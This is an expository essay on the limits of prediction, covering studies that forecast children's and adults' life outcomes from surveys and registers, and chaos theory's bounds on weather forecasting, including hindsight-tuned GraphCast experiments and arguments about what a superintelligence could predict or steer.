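To find out what the predictions had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best entry had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The person leading each interview knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction.

On a scale of 1 to 4, the model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy the researchers call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and normally worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. That term he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Both events happened after age 9, so the earlier surveys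 could not have recorded them.

In other cases the surveys could have recorded more. Lola's grades were 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. The surveys did not record that an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning when she was young, or that she could attend a better school by using her grandparents' address. Hennessey's grades were 1.25, below the predicted 2.71. At age 9 she had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. But her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, and a child whose mother was merely distant could have given the same answer.

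In the interviews, what mattered seemed to differ from one child to the next. They revealed no small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall, so adding variables might bring only slow progress.

These explanations are plausible, but hindsight makes them easier to find. Other children lose a parent or spend a term playing video games without their grades collapsing, and 40 families are too few to estimate how often that happens. We also cannot tell from the interviews how much of the total error each cause explains.

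### Hundreds of outcomes from the same study

Charles's story also suggests that the choice of outcome was part of the problem. Grades from a single term depend on temporary circumstances that would matter less in an average over several years. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this when it used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.06 for scales that combined several answers and 0.02 for the other outcomes.

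The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, but the overall median was only 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. For outcomes that were also in the original challenge, the results were similar to those of the winning teams.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These things tend to persist, so earlier records contain a lot of information about them.

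Cantrell and colleagues compared each result with a baseline that used only the single most informative variable. The median improvement was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was only 0.06. The gap was larger for height, where the best model scored 0.62 and the baseline, which used only the child's sex, scored 0.33. But adding the child's height ranking at age 9 raised the baseline to 0.62 as well.

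This is strong evidence that standard methods get little from these data beyond what one or two obvious variables provide. It does not show whether data on many more families would help, since each model was trained on at most about 1,700. The researchers also did not try some newer methods, such as networks trained in advance on many other tables of data.

### Records of whole populations

Government registers cover millions of people, so they offer a better test of whether the challenge simply had too few families. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a transformer trained on Danish records. The researchers turned each person's life into a sequence of events, such as salary payments and hospital diagnoses, and the model learned from these sequences much as a language model learns from text.

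One task was to predict which people between about 30 and 55 would die in the four years from January 2016. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. This was 11 per cent better than the baselines, which included actuarial life tables and simpler neural networks. Savcisens and colleagues contrasted their results with the Fragile Families Challenge and wrote that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

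The two results are closer than this suggests. The coefficient measures the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and what happened. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, about 17 per cent, which is no better than the challenge's best result for grades. The comparison is rough, because early death is a very different outcome and the researchers adjusted the coefficient for people whose fate was unknown. Among the people life2vec rated least likely to die, the researchers examined five deaths: two from accidents, two from cancer and one from a heart attack. Work and hospital records might well contain no warning of these.

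A Dutch competition allows a more direct comparison between data on more people and data with better variables. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked researchers to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. In one part of the competition, 147 researchers used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, while in the other, 12 teams used registers covering nearly 5.9 million people.

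The organizers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a birth for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Demographic baseline | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Baseline using stated plans to have children | – | 0.64 |
| Transformer trained on life sequences | 0.57 | – |
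| Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | – |
| Best entry (decision trees) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The first row is calculated from the share of people who had a child, 15 per cent in the registers and 22 per cent in the survey test. The best entries scored three times as high as the demographic baseline, but that baseline was weak. It predicted a birth only if the probability was above 50 per cent, which is rare, so it scored lower than predicting a birth for everyone. Several teams, by contrast, chose their cut-offs to maximise F1.

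The baseline that used people's own plans was much harder to beat. Only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat it, and the best did so by 19 per cent. People who say they hope to have a child within two years are in effect predicting that they will, and they know far more about their lives than any register records.

The survey's higher scores came partly from its larger share of births. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model still scored 0.63, slightly above the register model, even though it learned from fewer than 2,000 people and the register model learned from about 4 million. The survey model also had smaller squared errors on the same group of people.

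Training the best register model on only as many people as the survey had lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.50, but adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains. Removing the questions about plans to have children lowered the best survey model's score from 0.76 to 0.65. Predictions of births from the registers therefore seem to be limited mainly by the facts the registers lack, rather than by too few people, although another method might have learned more from the extra people.

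Sivak and colleagues also estimated the limit that chance in human reproduction places on these predictions. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, plans and luck, which affected how long conception took, whether a pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a population like the survey's, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception.

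The best real model scored 0.76, so this kind of luck explains only part of its error. The rest could come from missing facts or from other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. The best register model also predicted births less accurately the later they happened in the three years, as we would expect if new events kept changing people's lives.

### Life histories as text

Language models might reduce the learning error in another way, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about how lives usually go. In *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people from a German survey. The task was to predict the next event from part of a person's history.

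The method predicted the right kind of event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for a method based on decision trees and 52.9 per cent for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Its lead was much larger when the person's age also had to be right. It got both correct 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best of the other methods.

This is a large improvement over a reasonable baseline, but the task is easier than predicting a child's grades six years ahead because the next event often follows closely from the last one. For example, people who start military service almost always finish it. The result shows that a language model can learn the usual order and timing of events, but not that it could have predicted Bella's difficulties.

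The language model in the Dutch competition, called Cruijff, based its predictions on a text summary of each person's records. These summaries, described in *The Book of Life approach* (2025), were about three pages long. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, by Satish, Hafner and colleagues, reports that Cruijff predicted births more accurately than a simple demographic benchmark. Its accuracy improved when the researchers added a decision-tree model's predictions to the summaries, so those predictions evidently contained information from the records that Cruijff had not used.

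*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports more promising results from a different kind of data, essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at age 11. Together with genetic data and teachers' assessments, the essays explained 38 per cent of the differences in how far these people went in education. A model with social variables like those in the Fragile Families baseline did about as poorly as that baseline.

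So better data about a child can improve a prediction considerably. However, a child's final level of education should be easier to predict than one term's grades because it reflects many years of schooling. Predictions from the essays alone were about as accurate as predictions from the teachers' assessments, so they are weak evidence that a machine can detect things in a child's writing that a teacher misses. According to the study, its results may not apply to today's pupils.

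### Whether the outcomes are unpredictable in principle

Salganik and colleagues claimed only that prediction has practical limits in some settings. Their competition shows how well 160 teams could predict six outcomes from one data set in five months. It does not rule out better predictions from other methods or, especially, from other data sets.

To prove a limit even for this data set, researchers would need to know the irreducible error. They could measure it directly if they had many groups of children with identical records, but with 12,942 variables practically every child's record is unique. They can only estimate it indirectly, and an untried method might still predict better.

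Some of the challenge's error was probably learning error. The Dutch register model lost accuracy when trained on only about a thousand people, and the challenge's teams had only about twice as many examples, with far more variables than families. A superintelligence that understood child development much better might reduce this error because it would need fewer examples. But it could not distinguish between two children with identical records, even if their lives were about to become very different.

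At the other extreme, anyone who had watched Charles playing video games in the basement could have guessed that his grades would suffer. His grades were therefore predictable in principle, but probably not from the data the survey had collected on him by age 9. Small differences between children may also grow over time, as they do in chaotic systems such as the weather, but none of these studies measured how quickly that happens.

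Cantrell and colleagues suggest varying the time between the data and the outcome. For example, researchers could predict the same children's grades at 15 from records that end at age 9, 12 or 14, keeping the questions and the number of families the same. If the predictions improved sharply as the gap got shorter, changes after age 9 would be a major cause of the poor predictions. If they barely improved, missing facts, poor measurements or too few families would be more likely explanations.

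## Forecasting the weather

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also analyze all this data, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

Laplace imagined a mind with exact data, which no real observer has. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) answer him with chaos theory. Small errors grow exponentially in a *chaotic* system, so someone who knows the present almost exactly may still predict the future badly. The studies of children's lives did not measure how fast small differences grow, but meteorologists have estimated this many times for the weather.

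### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A simple example shows how a small measurement error can grow. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles each day and loses any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Someone who measured the first number as 0.301 would be wrong by 0.002 the next day, 0.004 the day after, and about half the range after nine days, even though they knew the rule perfectly.

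In a chaotic system, an initial error ε₀ typically grows to about ε₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is a number called the *Lyapunov exponent*. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting ε₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.5 °C and can tolerate 4 °C can forecast six days ahead, the time it takes the error to double three times. Instruments a thousand times better would add only (ln 1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another 20. Each extra bit of precision in the initial measurement adds two days, and calculation cannot make up for missing precision.

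Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a case where errors grow much faster. A ball, treated as a point, bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R, with gaps of length L between them. Suppose its path is uncertain by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball could meet surfaces whose angles differ by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles this difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the uncertainty has grown to at least

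(2L/R) × d.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk.

Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely the ball's starting position can be fixed, because fixing it more exactly makes the ball's velocity less certain. Heninger puts this limit at the size of an atom, but it is much smaller for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in principle have a starting uncertainty of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even that precision would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

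### Lorenz's two-week limit

According to the formula, better measurements always allow forecasts further ahead. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that this might not be true of the atmosphere. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids follow exact laws but look to any observer just like systems with real randomness.

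Air moves in patterns of every size, and his argument depends on errors growing faster in the smaller ones. An error about a gust of wind might double within minutes and spoil the forecast for a nearby cloud, then for a storm, and eventually for a whole continent. Placing instruments closer together lets forecasters measure smaller patterns, but it extends the forecast only by the short time errors take to spread from those patterns to slightly larger ones.

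Hossenfelder (2020), in *The Real Butterfly Effect*, illustrates the consequence with a network of instruments that allows a five-day forecast. Halving the distance between the instruments might add 2.5 days, halving it again 1.25 days, and so on. However many times we halve it, the forecast never extends past ten days.

The factor of one half is only an illustration. In the standard theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to change is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so each halving adds 63 per cent as much time as the one before. The total is 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. Ten halvings, from a spacing of 100 km to about 100 m, give more than 99 per cent of that total.

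This claim is much stronger than the popular version of the butterfly effect, in which a butterfly flapping its wings causes a distant tornado. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz used the phrase to mean an absolute limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, not just sensitivity to small errors. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes this limit as a horizon that stays fixed however small the initial uncertainty. Whether the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit is still an open mathematical question.

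According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main criticism of Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the 5/3 spectrum, a spread of energy across scales that makes small eddies much faster than large ones. In two-dimensional turbulence, the energy falls off more steeply towards small scales, and small eddies are hardly faster than large ones. Each halving would then add about the same amount of time, and there would be no fixed limit.

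Other critics doubt that the smallest motions matter much in practice. In *Butterfly effects*, a letter to Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Zeng write that a butterfly cannot cause a tornado because friction between molecules damps out such tiny movements. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large patterns may often be what limits forecasts of storms. If so, forecasters can still gain by measuring the large patterns better.

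*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, rather than to Lorenz. Errors in their early computer model doubled every five days, so they would grow about sevenfold in two weeks, or just under three doublings. Later studies with better models gave similar or slightly longer limits. One found that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others, which assumed a perfect model, put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

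### Learning about the past from the future

Because small differences grow, the future is hard to predict, but later observations can reveal fine detail about an earlier state. In the doubling example, suppose an observer records each day only whether the number is above or below one half. Doubling a number written in binary moves its digits one place to the left, so each day's record gives the next binary digit of the starting number. After 30 of these yes-or-no observations, the observer knows the starting number to about a billionth.

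Pinball works the same way. If everything else about the game were known exactly, measuring the ball's position at the twelfth bounce to within a couple of centimetres would reveal its starting position to within the width of an atom.

Weather services use this effect in a method called 4DVAR. They adjust their estimate of the atmosphere at the start of a period until a forecast from it fits the observations made later in the period. If an error doubles every day, it is 32 times as large after five days and much easier to detect.

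But this works only for differences that grow. Many others shrink, because friction slows the wind and heat spreads out. If somebody warms one corner of a room, an hour later a thermometer may not show which corner. Running the equations of the atmosphere backwards does not recover such details, because it magnifies every small error until the calculation breaks down.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained neural networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. A prediction counted as skilful if its departures from normal conditions had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real departures. Their network was skilful up to 9.1 days into the future but only 6.5 days into the past, so it is apparently harder to work out last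 week's weather from one day's weather than to predict next week's.

### Thirty-day forecasts made in hindsight

In their own experiment, Vonich and Hakim used later observations to look for starting conditions that would allow accurate forecasts beyond the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that takes the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It can forecast further ahead by using its own predictions as input. The version they used divides the world into cells one degree wide, about 110 km at the equator.

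They started with an ERA5 record of the atmosphere, ran a two-day forecast from it, and compared each step with the ERA5 record for that time. They then calculated how each of the roughly 10.8 million numbers in the starting record had affected the total error, changed them all slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. After many repetitions, they extended the forecast by three days and repeated the process, and they kept going until the forecast covered 14 or 32 days.

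Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The squared error after ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 starting times they extended the adjustment to 32 days. These forecasts were as good on day 15 as ordinary GraphCast forecasts on day 5, and they stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting record were about as large as the errors such records normally contain.

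Nobody could have found the adjustments without knowing the later weather, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting conditions exist. Finding them in advance would be extremely difficult because small errors in GraphCast double about once a day. A 30-day forecast would therefore need a starting record accurate to about a billionth of the error tolerated at the end. Longer forecasts needed adjustments too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, so Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit numbers.

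A more serious doubt is whether the adjustments corrected the starting record or only made up for faults in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted records to a different machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather. On day 4, when it benefited most, its error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of each adjusted record, which explains some of the difference, but much of GraphCast's improvement was probably specific to that model.

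Vonich and Hakim also argue that the atmosphere itself must be predictable for about 30 days at large scales, because the adjusted forecasts matched real weather and not just another run of the model. This does not follow. Suppose somebody tosses a coin once a day for 30 days and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the doubling rule starts from a number with those binary digits, its value will be above one half on exactly the days when the coin landed heads. The starting number matches all 30 tosses only because somebody chose it after seeing them. In the same way, a chaotic weather model may have a starting state that leads to the observed weather even if random small-scale events helped to produce that weather.

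GraphCast is much less flexible than this example. There were only 16 adjusted numbers for every 1,000 they had to match, although this ratio overstates how demanding the task was, because weather is similar at nearby places and times. Some of the adjustments were probably real corrections, because they formed sensible patterns. For example, they strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

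### Adjusting the model instead

Vonich and Hakim's *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026) reports an experiment that weakens their earlier argument. They left the starting record alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. Changing about 90,000 numbers in the model reduced the error on day 10 by 86 per cent, about as much as adjusting the starting record did. Changing only 1,536 numbers, about 0.004 per cent of the model, reduced it by 71 per cent.

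Adjusting the starting record and the model together did no better than adjusting either one alone, so the later weather could not show which of them the original error lay in. Le Verrier had the same problem with Neptune's mass and distance.

The researchers then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting record only if it improved both models' forecasts. Any other improvement had to come from changes to GraphCast. Over ten days, the adjusted starting records improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14. These adjustments are more likely to be real corrections, but they could still be wrong, since both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its mistakes.

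When they allowed a separate adjustment to GraphCast for each day, the error fell further, by 87 per cent over ten days. They could not tell how much of this was a real improvement and how much came from fitting the model to one particular stretch of weather. They wrote that the result "raises uncertainty" about whether the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit. That seems right, because the forecasts show that a model can follow the real weather for a month, but not that the weather at the start determined what came later.

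### What the AI models leave out

Long forecasts may also be easier for AI weather models because these models lack the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. Their errors grow exponentially, but very small errors do not grow faster than large ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same in four recent models. Errors spread to larger scales as expected, but the models poorly reproduced the fast early growth of tiny errors.

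Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which records the weather only at widely spaced points and times. They tested the idea on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. In the networks trained on only the slow variables, errors grew about an eighth as fast as in the system itself.

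The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, whose small errors grow in a way much closer to what Lorenz described, was skilful for only 2.0 days. However, the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step adds a new error, so the small-scale motions may not cause the whole difference.

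Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions without following each one. Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that the missing growth might not be a fault, because small motions may affect large ones only weakly. Neither set of experiments settles this, since both rely on models trained on coarse data.

The success of these models also shows that an estimate of how much data a task needs may hold for only one method. Scientists once doubted that anybody could forecast the weather by learning from past records, and one estimate put the amount needed at 10³⁰ years. Current models learned from about 40 years of records. The old estimate was based on searching the records for a day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next. Neural networks can instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learn from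 a storm in one region to similar storms elsewhere.

### Predicting and steering

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would put low limits on some abilities of even a superintelligence, which they define as a mind with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could not measure anything perfectly, so its forecasts of chaotic systems would eventually fail, and the time before they failed would grow only slowly as its instruments improved. They suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because a superintelligence could not always predict their reactions.

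A forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting its exact course. For example, a forecaster can't say a year ahead whether it will rain in London on 1 July, but can say that July will probably be warmer than January. Broad patterns can also stay predictable for longer than daily weather. Buizza reports in *Living with the butterfly effect* that the monthly forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts have improved significantly since 2004, particularly for large, slow events. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

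In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger goes further and writes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers on LessWrong strongly disagreed in their replies, and the way professionals play supports them. As Heninger says, professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, avoiding the disks. One reply quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

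A player who can keep intervening also needs much less precision. If the uncertainty grows fivefold at each bounce, someone who could measure the ball's path to within 2 mm and correct it every time could keep it within 1 cm of its intended path indefinitely, without needing to know where it would be 12 bounces later. Engineers control hot plasma in fusion reactors similarly, using systems that react very quickly but are not especially sophisticated.

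Some readers of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push can eventually have a huge effect. Others replied that steering requires a forecast of what the push will do. Both points are correct. With good enough measurements, a superintelligence might use a small push to change a storm's position a few days later. But it could not use a single push today to choose the weather on a date far beyond its forecast horizon. For that, it would have to keep measuring and pushing, and other people might be pushing back.

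Controlling the chaotic part is often unnecessary. In an example from one of the replies about pinball, a government worried about hurricanes could change its taxes and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. The government would not need to forecast any particular hurricane, only to know that some will come.
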